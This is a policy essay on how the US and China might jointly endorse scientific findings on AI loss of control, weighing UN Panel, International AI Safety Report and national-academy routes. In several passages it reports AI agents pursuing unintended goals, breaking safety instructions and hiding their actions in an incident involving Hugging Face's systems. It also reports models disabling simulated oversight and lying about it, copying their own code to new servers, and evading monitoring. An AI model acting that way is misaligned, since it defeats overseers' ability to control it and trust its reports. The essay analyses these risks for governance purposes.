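The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably "direct, constrain or stop" a system that acts on its own. Because this definition describes what people can't do, it avoids most of Salvaggio's objection. It would also be useful to the two governments, because the first possible topic on Yuyuan Tantian's list for the November talks was a common way to grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control.

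Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the Panel, said researchers had long warned that three conditions could together lead to loss of control: an agent has a misaligned goal, meaning one its developers did not intend; it is capable enough to pursue that goal; and its surroundings allow it to. All three were present in this incident, in a system outside the laboratory.

The Panel draws two lessons. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not improving as fast as the systems they are meant to contain. The more serious one is that the way companies currently train agents can lead them to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, better safeguards would help only until agents understood them well enough to plan around them. People stopped these agents, but the Panel concludes that this does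 not guarantee people can reliably control agents today, particularly as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

In the brief, the Panel also finds that a failure at one company could spread to other organizations and across borders, and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It cites aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as fields that manage serious risks through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, but warns that these methods may not be enough for more capable agents.

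The Panel separates what happened in 2026 from what similar mechanisms might do in more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the lack of a prediction as evidence that people will stay in control. An approved text would need the same separation, because a government could then accept the account of the incident while doubting the forecasts.

Washington and Beijing would probably find the cybersecurity lesson easy to approve, since neither has much reason to defend careless security at a private company. The lesson about training is harder to approve because it implies that the usual way of building agents is unsafe, and companies in both countries build them. One incident would be weak evidence for such a broad claim, so the Panel considers it alongside wider research on misaligned agents. But much of the public evidence about the incident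 comes from OpenAI and the investigators it worked with. Chinese delegates could reasonably ask to see the underlying records before approving the lesson, and the Panel has no power to make an American company hand them over.

### Why governments do not approve the text

The Panel's press release says its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", but some states wanted the opposite. On February 19, 2025, Iraq spoke for China and the Group of 77 (2025), a bloc of developing countries, and asked for a structure "akin to the IPCC". It would have a plenary of government representatives, a bureau of experts elected by member states, and independent scientists doing the work below them. Oweke, who represented the Group of 77 in the AI negotiations, recalls the bloc asking for something more limited, so its demands probably shrank as the talks went on. Because Iraq also spoke for China,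 Beijing is on record, at least through a group position, as favoring a strong role for governments.

In the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the two diplomats running the negotiations, from Costa Rica and Spain, proposed a panel of independent experts, with a selection committee overseeing open nominations. Two weeks later the Group of 77 and China "strongly" rejected the committee. They argued that the Panel needed "political legitimacy and scientific credibility", and that this required separate roles for states and scientists.

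The diplomats then tried a compromise in which the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to oversee the reports and the Assembly would elect another 40 people to contribute to them, according to the draft summarized in Hi-Network's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). By June they had replaced this with a single panel of 40. Under the second revised draft, in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General was to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments.

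That version had little support. Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, called it "a clear regression" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) because it dropped an independent committee that would have helped choose the members. The organization also reported that the developing countries' bloc and China were not ready to support the text because they wanted more help for developing countries and a stronger role for states.

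In July the diplomats removed the reference to government nominations. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) called this the "final draft" in their letter and gave governments until the next afternoon to object. But the resolution the Assembly adopted in August mentions government nominations again and includes the limit of two members per nationality, which the July draft had left out.

So governments gained some influence over who joins the Panel but none over what it writes. The Group of 77 and China accepted the result but still called for "a strong intergovernmental framework". The richer countries that opposed government influence got most of what they wanted. The September brief suggests why they cared, since an approval meeting in the same weeks would have given Washington a chance to soften findings about an American company.

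### The missing rules of procedure

Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the resolution does not explain how the Panel should set its rules of procedure and working methods. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they compromised on a vague text. In the climate and biodiversity bodies, a plenary of member states decides such rules, including how experts prepare a report and how the body handles conflicts of interest.

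The resolution does not explain how the Panel settles disputes among its members, whether outside scientists must review drafts, or how it corrects errors. These gaps would worry any government considering whether to sign the Panel's findings. An official who had signed a finding could face awkward questions if it turned out that only 21 of the 40 members had supported it.

The Panel does have some rules, however. Members serve as UN "experts on mission" and promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government. Drafting staff answer to the Panel on content. For the July report, members met in person for three days and held more than 60 online meetings, and they described the result as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts. The Panel could also fill much of the gap in its rules by publishing a procedure for outside review and printing dissenting views beside the findings,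 without asking the Assembly for permission. Until it does, officials have to judge the process by its results.

### Adding approval to the Panel's work

The most thorough way to add approval would be to create the plenary of states that the developing countries' bloc first proposed. Delegates would approve a summary and accept the longer report behind it, as they do at IPBES. The Assembly could make this change when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for the Panel, in the session that opens in September 2027. Under the resolution, it may decide then whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference.

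States would first have to agree on the plenary's rules, especially on whether it decides by consensus. If it did, the United States and China would each have a veto, but so would the other 191 member states. States would also have to find money, because the Panel relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. Its donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation.

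The Panel would lose the independence that the richer countries insisted on, and some scientists might leave or decline to join. The benefit would also come late, since Minkara gives February 11, 2029 as the end of the current members' terms. If the Assembly created a plenary in late 2027 and the plenary needed a year to settle its rules, it might approve only one of those members' reports. These are serious drawbacks if the aim is to get two governments to sign a few findings about AI agents.

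An Assembly resolution on the Panel's findings would be simpler, because any member state could propose one and the Panel's rules could stay as they are. The verb would determine how much approval the resolution expressed. By the Assembly's convention, "takes note of" neither approves nor disapproves of a report. "Welcomes" is warmer, and "endorses" would express support for the report as a whole. To show that the US and China approved specific findings, the resolution would have to repeat them, and both countries would have to support it, since a majority could pass it over Washington's objection, as happened with the appointment of the Panel's members.

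The co-chairs of the next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These could include a sentence accepting the Panel's definition of loss of control, although a declaration, which the July draft of the founding resolution had called for governments to negotiate, would have been stronger. But the consultations concern policy priorities, so governments could end up trading over a scientific finding. The Group of 77 describes help with building its members' own AI capacity as its first priority. A government might offer to accept a sentence about AI agents in return for more of that help, even if it had no view on the evidence. Panel members who expected a vote on each year's report might also start choosing words that would pass.

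A joint statement by the United States and China would need only those two governments to agree. They could endorse a few sentences from the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, such as its definition of loss of control and its finding that stopping one incident gives no assurance about more capable systems. This would count as approval even though the Panel wrote the sentences. The two governments would also have to agree on the Chinese wording. The Panel offers the executive summary of its July report in all six UN languages, including Chinese, but the full report only in English and French. The summary contains the main conclusion about control, but the details are in the full report.

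The hard part would be handling a delegate's request to change the wording, because the Panel's members would not be in the room and a sentence rewritten by officials would no longer be a finding by scientists. The governments could ask the co-chairs whether the evidence supported the new version. Answering would not break the members' promise to refuse instructions, provided that the Panel remained free to say no and published its answer. Alternatively, the two governments could start earlier by asking the Panel for a brief on the questions they most want settled. The UN Scientific Panel on AI writes that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". A joint statement would then list the Panel's answers that both governments accepted.

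The statement's omissions would still hurt the Panel, because readers would notice them. Washington might refuse to sign the finding that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Beijing might object to the July report's warning that highly capable open-source models are difficult to control. Nobody can withdraw such a model after its release, and Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. Each government could agree to drop the sentence that the other disliked. The Panel's own text would not change, but officials in other countries might conclude that the two governments with the most advanced AI had rejected those findings.

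## The case for adding government approval to the International AI Safety Report

The main argument for using the International AI Safety Report is that the hardest part of an assessment, a long technical text by more than 100 experts, is already finished. Washington and Beijing would only have to agree on a summary, which runs to three pages in the 2026 edition. The report also covers loss of control in more depth than the UN Panel's July report. An eight-page section in the 2026 edition describes the capabilities an AI system would need to escape human control, why it might act against its developers' wishes, and what researchers have seen in experiments.

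Both governments also supported the report at the beginning. They were among the participants at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 who agreed to back an "international, independent and inclusive" review of the most advanced AI, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Joe Biden's administration represented the US at the summit, so Trump's officials may not feel bound by that agreement.

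### Who decides the wording

As the summit's host, the UK appointed Bengio as chair and provided a secretariat. In February 2024 it published rules that it said were inspired by the practice of bodies such as the IPCC. But the rules give governments far less power than they have in the IPCC. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final say on the report's scope, writers and content, "including wording in the final version".

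For the 2026 edition, Bengio led a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts on their own subjects. A combined draft then went to senior advisers, company and civil society reviewers, and the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organizations. The senior advisers included two Tsinghua University professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The company reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none of China's big AI developers. Bengio and colleagues say the writers used the comments "where appropriate", so the writers were free to reject any of them.

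Under the 2024 rules, the advisory panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat try to get its members to agree. If they fail, Bengio decides, and members who still disagree can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. A government can therefore be sure of getting no more than that through its nominee. The rules formally cover only the first report, and no later set appears in the public record. But Bengio and colleagues describe much the same arrangement for 2026, when the panel "provided technical feedback only".

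The two governments have used their nominations differently. In July 2025 China's nominee was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the US nominee was Abby Warren, a senior lawyer at the Commerce Department, according to the member list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The same page says that panel members will "share and promote the findings" in their own countries. This doesn't commit their governments to anything, though it sounds close to endorsement, and the 2026 edition states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The United States did not back that edition and was no longer among the 29 nominating nations by the time it came out.

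The secretariat recruits writers, collects the panel's comments and coordinates edits. Of the 14 staff listed in the 2026 edition, nine work at the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, and five work at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal where Bengio is based. The British Crown owns the report's copyright but lets anyone reuse the text under an open license, so the US and Chinese governments could copy sentences into their own statement without asking Britain for permission.

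### The 2026 finding on loss of control

Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They concluded that current systems could not yet cause this, though they were improving in relevant ways. A system would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The evidence on capabilities came mostly from laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, researchers gave a model access to what they presented as its own code, and it copied the code to new servers. But agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Experts disagreed widely about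 the danger. Some thought human extinction was plausible, while others expected that AI would never become capable enough or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

The evidence in that edition stops at December 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Bengio and colleagues had written that researchers saw only rudimentary forms of the relevant capabilities, in specific laboratory settings. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* reports that Bengio saw three conditions in the incident. These are almost the same as the conditions in the February edition, so its framework has held up better than its conclusion about capabilities.

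The incident does not directly contradict the February finding, because people regained control and the finding concerns cases where they could not do so at a bearable cost. The UN Panel's definition is looser and leaves out the cost of regaining control. Two governments wanting to sign a finding would first have to choose one of these definitions. They would also have to date any statement that current systems cannot cause loss of control, or it would look careless after the events of 2026.

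### Whether there will be a third edition

As of early December 2026, neither a third edition nor its chair had been publicly announced. The UK government agreed with the participating countries to run the secretariat until they settle on "a suitable long-term international home". It announced Bengio as chair only for 2025, though he stayed on to publish the February 2026 edition. He has since taken a role on the UN Panel as well.

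Some weak signs suggest that the work will continue. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, lists Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, as a contributor affiliated with the International AI Safety Report. Both full editions came out shortly before an international AI summit. According to the International AI Safety Report's (2026) release announcing the second, its findings would inform the summit in India that month. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, and a third edition could be timed for it. Bengio's team could also correct the loss-of-control finding sooner, in one of the short Key Updates it has issued between editions.

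This uncertainty affects the choice of approval step. Governments need a new edition if they want to negotiate a summary before publication, but they can start with the February report if they only want to sign findings from a finished one.

### Line-by-line approval by every nominating country

The most ambitious option would be for governments to approve the report's summary the way they approve the IPCC's. Bengio's team would draft the three pages as it does now. Delegates from the 29 nominating nations and the European Union would then go through every sentence with the lead writers before publication. The UN and the OECD, which also nominate panel members, could observe. The United States would have to nominate someone again, or the others would have to offer it a seat anyway. Otherwise, one of the two governments whose approval matters most would be absent.

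With the United States back, there would be 31 delegations. If they decided by consensus, any one of them could block a sentence. The delegations would then have to soften the sentence, drop it or record the dispute in a footnote.

A majority vote would prevent one country from holding up the text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a design of this kind for the UN before the General Assembly settled the UN Panel's rules. Under that proposal, a council of governments could revise the report's language if two-thirds of its members backed the change. It would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it by the same majority.

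A two-thirds majority of 31 delegations is 21 votes, so the other 29 could approve a finding about AI agents even if the United States and China both objected. The result would no longer be a US–China-approved assessment. The rules could require both countries to be in the majority, but the other delegations would probably not agree to give two members a veto that they did not have themselves.

Under either voting rule, the scientists' summary could change, and the writers might have to edit the chapters to match it. Bengio would lose final authority over the wording, though he could keep a narrower right to refuse any change that the evidence did not support. If he used that right, the delegates would be left with a sentence they would not approve. In return, around 30 governments would back the findings that survived, far more than the two behind a bilateral statement.

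### A short US–China statement

The two governments could instead leave the report unchanged and sign a separate page listing the findings they both accept. After the report came out, each would appoint a small team of scientists and diplomats. The teams would separately mark the sentences they could accept, then compare lists. Any sentence on both lists would go into the draft of the page, and the teams would spend their meetings on the rest.

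The officials could include or omit a finding, but they could not change the scientists' wording. Each finding they included would appear with its page number, the date of the edition and an agreed Chinese translation, and either government could add a short comment underneath.

Either government could veto any finding on the page, but a veto would remove only that finding. The published report would not change. Bessent and He could sign the statement for the US–China AI Dialogue without the United States first rejoining the advisory panel.

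But the selection itself could mislead readers. The 2026 summary says that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, then warns that they are improving. A government that wanted to reassure people could propose the first half alone. Before the signing, the report's lead writers should check whether each chosen passage still means the same thing on its own, and publish their answer. They would have no veto, but governments would find it awkward to sign a passage that the writers had called misleading.

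The positions in this example are invented. Suppose the two teams meet in early 2027 to discuss the 2026 edition, beginning with four of its findings on loss of control.

The first finding is that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". Both teams have seen this in their own countries' models. The Chinese scientists point out that the examples printed with the finding come from an OpenAI model, and ask for a comment saying that the report contains less evidence on Chinese models. The Americans agree, and the teams include the finding with the comment underneath.

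The second, that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly, takes five minutes, because it costs neither side anything.

The third finding is that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. The American officials want to include it because it undercuts calls for strict regulation. The Chinese team objects that the evidence is more than a year old and predates the Hugging Face incident. The Americans offer to add "as of December 2025" in a comment, and the lead writers insist on keeping the warning that systems are improving. The Chinese team still refuses because newspapers would quote the reassuring half and omit the date, so the finding is left off the page.

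The last is that there is not enough evidence to determine whether today's capabilities and tendencies would "scale and generalise to loss of control risk in the future". American officials worry at first that this supports precaution. Then one of them notices that people who want to wait for better evidence could also quote it, and both governments accept the statement.

The half-page signed statement contains three findings. A minister could learn from it that the American and Chinese governments both say an AI system may still be dangerous after passing its safety tests. That would be useful to a regulator whose rules depend on such tests. But the statement does not cover whether today's agents could escape permanently, because the teams dropped the only finding that addressed it.

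### Accepting the report without changing it

Formal acceptance would cover more of the report but commit each government less firmly to any one sentence. Bengio's team would write everything, and the two governments would then declare it a fair account of the evidence. If each government sent its own letter, neither could veto the other's, and a deadlock would mean only that one letter was missing. Either government could block a joint declaration. The scientists' text would stay the same in both cases.

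If the decision is all-or-nothing, a government might reject the whole report over one passage. The 2026 edition also covers jobs, AI companions, biological weapons and openly released models, and Beijing could accept everything about loss of control but still refuse because of the section on open models. Asking governments to accept only the eight pages on loss of control would be easier. The governments could also agree that anyone who refused must list specific errors, with evidence, and that Bengio would reply in public, which would make a vague complaint about bias look weak.

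It would be better for governments to accept a third edition than the current one, because those eight pages include the statement that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". A government that accepted them now would be calling that a fair account of the evidence, even though the evidence has changed over the past year. It could avoid this by accepting the section only as a description of research up to December 2025.

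The two governments could also accept the loss-of-control section as fair and sign a short statement of the few findings in it that they wanted to endorse word for word. The IPCC makes a similar distinction between its chapters and its summary, but here delegates would not change the scientists' wording in either the section or the signed findings.

### Would approval cost the report its independence?

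Many scientists would object to any approval step. People cite the International AI Safety Report because independent experts wrote it and no government could make them change it. If American officials could soften passages about American companies, and Chinese officials could soften passages about openly released models, readers would not know which sentences were the scientists' own. Some experts might also refuse to work on the next edition.

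*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) proposed dealing with this by dividing the work between two organizations. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the paper, written with an AI governance group at Oxford, a year before the UN Panel existed. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the paper suggested that the UN focus on building consensus among governments, even if that was slow. A separate organization would rely on academic experts to assess extreme risks on a shorter schedule, and its work would feed into the UN's.

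Governments approve neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN Panel's text, so there are now two scientific reports and no process for governments to agree on what either one means. A signed US–China statement would fill a little of that gap. It would also keep the separation between scientists and governments that Pouget and colleagues wanted, because the scientists would finish their work before the governments began theirs.

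This is a good reply to the objection as far as the text is concerned, because anyone who suspected the two governments of hiding something could read in the report what they had left out. The report can also stay independent while interested parties comment on it. OpenAI and Anthropic already comment on drafts of a report about the risks of their own products, and this is tolerable because the writers can ignore their comments.

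The reply is weaker on pressure before publication. A government that planned to sign a statement would have a new reason to push for wording that suited it, through its nominee on the advisory panel. Bengio could refuse, as he can now. But the writers, like UN Panel members facing a vote, might start choosing wording they expected governments to accept, and no rule would catch that. The governments could reduce this risk by starting their talks only after the report was published and by not telling the writers in advance which findings they hoped to use.

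Line-by-line approval has no comparable defense, because most people would see only the negotiated summary. If governments chose it anyway, Bengio's team could publish its own draft of the summary on the same day, so that readers could see what the delegates had changed.

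## The case for parallel national academy reviews

Under parallel national reviews, the governments would sign only findings that their own academies had reached separately. With the bilateral group, the UN Panel or the International AI Safety Report, each government would be asked to sign text that foreigners had helped to write.

With parallel reviews, wary officials in each country would read findings from their own scientists. If the Chinese Academy of Engineering told Beijing that people could not reliably stop a certain kind of AI agent, officials there could not dismiss the finding as an American excuse for tighter controls on China. Cai Cuihong's complaint about risk assessments that the United States defines alone would be much weaker. Each academy might also use evidence that its government would never send abroad, since both the National Academies and the Chinese Academy of Engineering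 have procedures for classified material.

Agreement between two separate reviews is also better evidence for a claim than a negotiated sentence, which shows only that both governments found the wording acceptable. Suppose each committee has a one-in-five chance of wrongly concluding that a containment method works. If their mistakes were unrelated, the chance of both making this one would be one in 25. In practice, the committees would read many of the same papers, often from the same few American companies. A flaw in those papers could mislead both committees, so the real chance would probably be between one in 25 and one in five.

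### How the US National Academies produce a study

The National Academy of Sciences has advised the American government since 1863. Its charter, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine*, requires it to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report" on scientific subjects when a government department asks.

The academies' most authoritative product is the consensus study, and most studies begin with a request from a federal agency. Staff and board members work out the study's questions, length and cost with the agency, then write the questions into a "statement of task", according to the academies' description reprinted by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016). The executive committee of the academies' governing board must approve the task, work plan and budget, according to the National Academies. The academies then choose a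 committee with the expertise and balance of views the task requires. Most of the authors are unpaid volunteers, and the agency usually funds the study from its appropriations, according to NCHPAD, an American health information center.

Congress can also order a study by directing an agency to pay for it. But even one country's academy can fail to agree on an answer. In 1980 Congress authorized a comprehensive academy study of carbon dioxide and climate. The committee members could not agree on an integrated assessment, so they signed individual chapters, and the economists' conclusions contrasted with those of the physical scientists, according to bleu255's *1983 National Academy Report Changing Climate*, a web page that draws on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway.

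Before publication, outside experts who are anonymous to the committee review the draft. The National Academies ask them to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, regardless of whether they agree with the findings. Under the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, even the sponsor cannot see the report until this review is complete. Federal law also bars an agency from using an academy committee's advice if the agency managed or controlled the committee. American officials could therefore help write the questions for an AI study but could not negotiate the wording of the answers. The finished report represents the National Academies' position on those questions, and the government is free to ignore it.

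The academies turn down work that lacks a sufficient evidence base or would require them to make value judgments. They could probably accept a question about how often AI agents have escaped from tests and how people stopped them. They would be more likely to refuse if the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, asked them for the probability that humans lose control of AI by 2040.

### How the Chinese academies advise Beijing

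The Chinese academies' assigned jobs include advising the state. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, have made the Chinese Academy of Sciences the country's official think tank for science and technology, according to the preface to the academy's *中国科学院院士咨询建议* (2026) ("Advice from Members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences").

The Chinese Academy of Engineering has published rules for its advisory projects in *中国工程院科技战略咨询项目管理办法* (2025) ("Measures for Managing Strategic Consulting Projects"). The Party leadership and the State Council can assign topics, while ministries, academy members and the academy's own consulting committee can suggest them. The academy's Party group, the Communist Party's leadership team within the academy, makes the final decision on each project. A major project normally needs at least ten members from three of the academy's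 divisions and lasts one to two years. The Party group can also set up emergency projects in response to unexpected events. The central government funds the work, and the academy usually owns the results, under its *中国工程院院士科技咨询工作管理规定* (2025) ("Rules on Members' Consulting Work").

The main readers are officials. A major project must normally send at least one report or set of recommendations to the Central Committee and the State Council. The team may also publish its results in journals or books, "prudently" and within a limited scope, if it follows secrecy rules. When the project ends, reviewers judge whether the team completed its tasks and assess the work's social and academic effect. The rules do not provide for anonymous outside experts to check the findings, a step the American academies include.

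They do tell teams to seek written approval from national or provincial authorities, or to get ministries to adopt their results. The academy's strategy institute in Guangdong province (中国工程科技发展战略广东研究院) goes further. Its *关于开展2026年咨询研究项目申报工作的通知* (2025) ("Notice on Applications for 2026 Consulting Projects") requires each major or key project to win at least one favorable written comment from a senior official. A scientist who needs such a comment has a reason to avoid findings that officials will dislike.

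Members can still criticize officials, at least below the national level. The Academy of Sciences' volume contains roughly 40 pieces of advice, including a proposal to stop local governments from overinvesting in AI computing centers. But it is hard to imagine the academy publishing a finding that the national leadership had rejected. Beijing would trust the academy's review partly because it has so much influence over the people writing it.

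### What each side has started

Neither side has publicly begun a study of loss of control. The National Academies' own summary of their AI work, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026), covers jobs, biotechnology, scientific research and cybersecurity. The closest work to a loss-of-control study is the cybersecurity paper, *Implications of Recent Advancements in Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026). The academies called it a rapid expert consultation, which is a quicker product than a consensus study. It had only three authors, and a family fund supported the program behind it.

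Congress might also prefer a commission to an academy review. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls for a bipartisan group from government and the private sector to propose solutions, like the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. A commission and an academy review could coexist, but a commission mixes evidence with policy, so Chinese scientists would have more trouble matching its findings with theirs.

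The Chinese Academy of Engineering is funding a project closer to the subject, on national guardrails for large AI models (project 2025-XZ-08). The funding supported *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by Li, Qi and Fang, which applies its framework to AI that helps doctors make decisions. There is no public sign that the project has produced a finding on agents that escape human control.

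The two sides have already covered one subject at almost the same time, by coincidence. In June 2026, the National Academies released their cybersecurity consultation, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin published an article on the same subject in its sixth issue of the year. That article, *Artificial intelligence for cybersecurity* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes attacks that change quickly and are harder to spot, along with opportunities for defense. According to *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), the American consultation likewise found that AI was expanding what both attackers and defenders could do. The agreement is encouraging, but very general. Nobody had given the two groups the same questions, so a reader cannot tell whether they would agree on anything more precise, such as how soon AI could break into a power company without human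 help.

### A procedure for matched studies

Matched studies would need the same questions from the start. The academies could agree on a page in English and Chinese with three or four questions, a definition of each important term and a cutoff date for evidence. They would also need a common scale for likelihood. If "likely" meant more than two chances in three to the Americans and more than one in two to the Chinese, the reviews could appear to agree when they did not. The National Academies' governing board and the Chinese academies' leaders would each have to approve this page without changing it. The Chinese Academy of Engineering could use its existing category for international consulting projects.

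The committees would then work separately. They could share reading lists and raw test results, but not their conclusions. Neither academy specializes in testing advanced models, so each would rely on experts in its own country. The American committee could ask CAISI, and the Chinese committee could ask members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. The network grew out of concerns that a small group of Chinese scientists began to raise in the late 2010s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

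Next, the committees would exchange drafts, but the US National Academies keep every draft confidential, even after the report is out. They could make an exception, or the two sides could swap texts once the American review was complete but before either report was published. Each committee would have perhaps a month to point out the other's factual errors. A committee could correct a misread experiment, but it should change its judgments only if the correction affected them. Otherwise the committees would start adjusting their conclusions to match each other's, and their agreement would be worth less.

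Four authors from each committee would then meet to put the findings side by side in a joint table. They would record disagreements rather than try to settle them, noting whether each came from different evidence or from a different reading of the same evidence, and what new result might resolve it.

Finally, each government would have three months to accept or reject each matched finding in the table and give its reasons. The two governments would then sign a statement of the findings they both accepted. In the invented example below, the two reviews agree on the evidence but differ on how likely serious trouble is.

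| Question | American review | Chinese review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have AI agents left test environments without permission? | Yes, strong evidence | Yes, strong evidence | Agree |
| Do some models behave differently when they recognize a test? | Yes, strong evidence | Yes, strong evidence | Agree |
| Do present monitoring tools catch every attempt to escape? | No, moderate evidence | No, moderate evidence | Agree |
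| Will an agent stay out of human control for more than a month before 2030? | Likely | Unlikely | Differ |

The two committees might read the same studies of escaped agents and still disagree. The American committee might expect agents to get better at hiding on rented computers, while the Chinese committee might expect the companies renting out those computers to notice the agents and shut them down. To test this, an agent could try to rent computing power under a false name, with the companies' consent. The result could show which committee was closer to the truth. In the meantime, both governments could sign the first three rows. A minister would then know that monitoring tools miss some escape attempts and that scientists disagree about how much this matters.

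The National Academies might refuse to take up a question like the one in the fourth row. If they did, the table would have only the first three rows, and the committees would agree on every question they had been allowed to discuss.

### Acid rain and two reviews of the same evidence

The United States and Canada once tried something close to this. In the late 1970s Canadians were worried about acid rain, which forms when sulfur and nitrogen pollution turns to acid in the air, often far from the smokestacks that released it. The two governments' *Memorandum of Intent Concerning Transboundary Air Pollution*, signed on August 5, 1980, set up joint work groups. One was to assess the damage and propose how far the pollution would have to fall, while others studied how it traveled and what it would cost to control. The two foreign ministries chaired the committee overseeing the groups, whose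 reports were due by January 1982.

The mood changed after Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981. According to Bankes and Saunders in *Acid Rain*, a Canadian official complained that people with no expertise were rewriting conclusions and that one group had had three American chairmen in succession. The reports came out in January 1983, a year late. The American and Canadian members of the group on damage agreed that acid deposition had harmed sensitive lakes and streams in both countries, and that less sulfur would mean less harm. The Canadians proposed a limit of 20 kilograms per hectare per year. The Americans replied that nobody knew enough to set any limit, although the same Canadian official recalled that the group had earlier accepted this one.

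Each country then reviewed the reports separately, at the US government's insistence. Canada gave the job to its national academy, the Royal Society of Canada, whose panel included scientists from the United States, Denmark and Sweden. The American government chose the White House science office instead of the National Academy of Sciences, and the office appointed only Americans. The Canadian panel endorsed the limit of 20 kilograms, said it was, if anything, too lax, and concluded that sulfur dioxide emissions had to fall. The American panel agreed that acid rain was real and a problem "for which solutions should be sought", but recommended starting with the most economical steps.

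The two panels had the same reports and agreed on the basic facts, but each panel's recommendations were close to its own government's position, as critics of parallel reviews would predict. *Scientists and Acid Rain Policy in Canada and the United States* (1997), a study based on surveys of scientists, describes a debate marked by mistrust between the two countries' researchers. The two countries did not sign an Air Quality Agreement until 1991. The list of earlier steps in its preamble, quoted in the Government of Canada's *Transboundary air*, includes the 1980 memorandum and a 1986 report by special envoys, but neither of the 1983 reviews.

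This case is an imperfect test of academies because only one took part. In the same year, a committee of the National Research Council, the American academies' operating arm, found no evidence that sulfur deposition would fall by a much smaller proportion than emissions, which was close to the Royal Society's view that halving deposition would require halving emissions. According to Wetstone and Rosencranz, the two academies also had a joint committee on acid precipitation. If Washington had given the review to its own academy, the two countries might have reached much closer conclusions.

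An agreement on AI reviews should therefore name the academies in advance, so that neither government can switch to a friendlier panel when it expects an unfavorable finding. It should also avoid questions like the one about the 20-kilogram limit, where a number in a scientific report leads directly to costs for industry.

### When American and Chinese academies worked together

American and Chinese academies have cooperated for decades, though usually by writing a single report together rather than separate ones. In 2008 they published *Energy Futures and Urban Air Pollution*, which compared Pittsburgh and Los Angeles with Huainan and Dalian in China, and in 2010 they published *The Power of Renewables*. Both reports show that the academies can staff and finish a joint project. They are weaker evidence that the academies could do the same on AI, because neither government had to sign the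 findings and the subject was much less sensitive.

A nuclear security glossary, also from 2008, dealt with a more dangerous subject by only defining terms. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences wrote it with the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, which belongs to a Chinese peace association and not to either academy. They agreed on about 1,000 terms in English and Chinese. The glossary made later negotiators less likely to misunderstand each other, though it did not resolve any dispute about nuclear weapons.

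Researchers have begun similar work on AI. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019, and each side has separately published three reports on AI terms, according to Tsinghua's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) ("AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the US"). The academies could begin their page of definitions with the terms that both sets of reports define the same way.

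The gene-editing summit of December 2015 was more ambitious. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, two American academies and Britain's Royal Society brought scientists to Washington to discuss whether anyone should edit human embryos to produce children. The organizers concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. No government signed the statement. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos.

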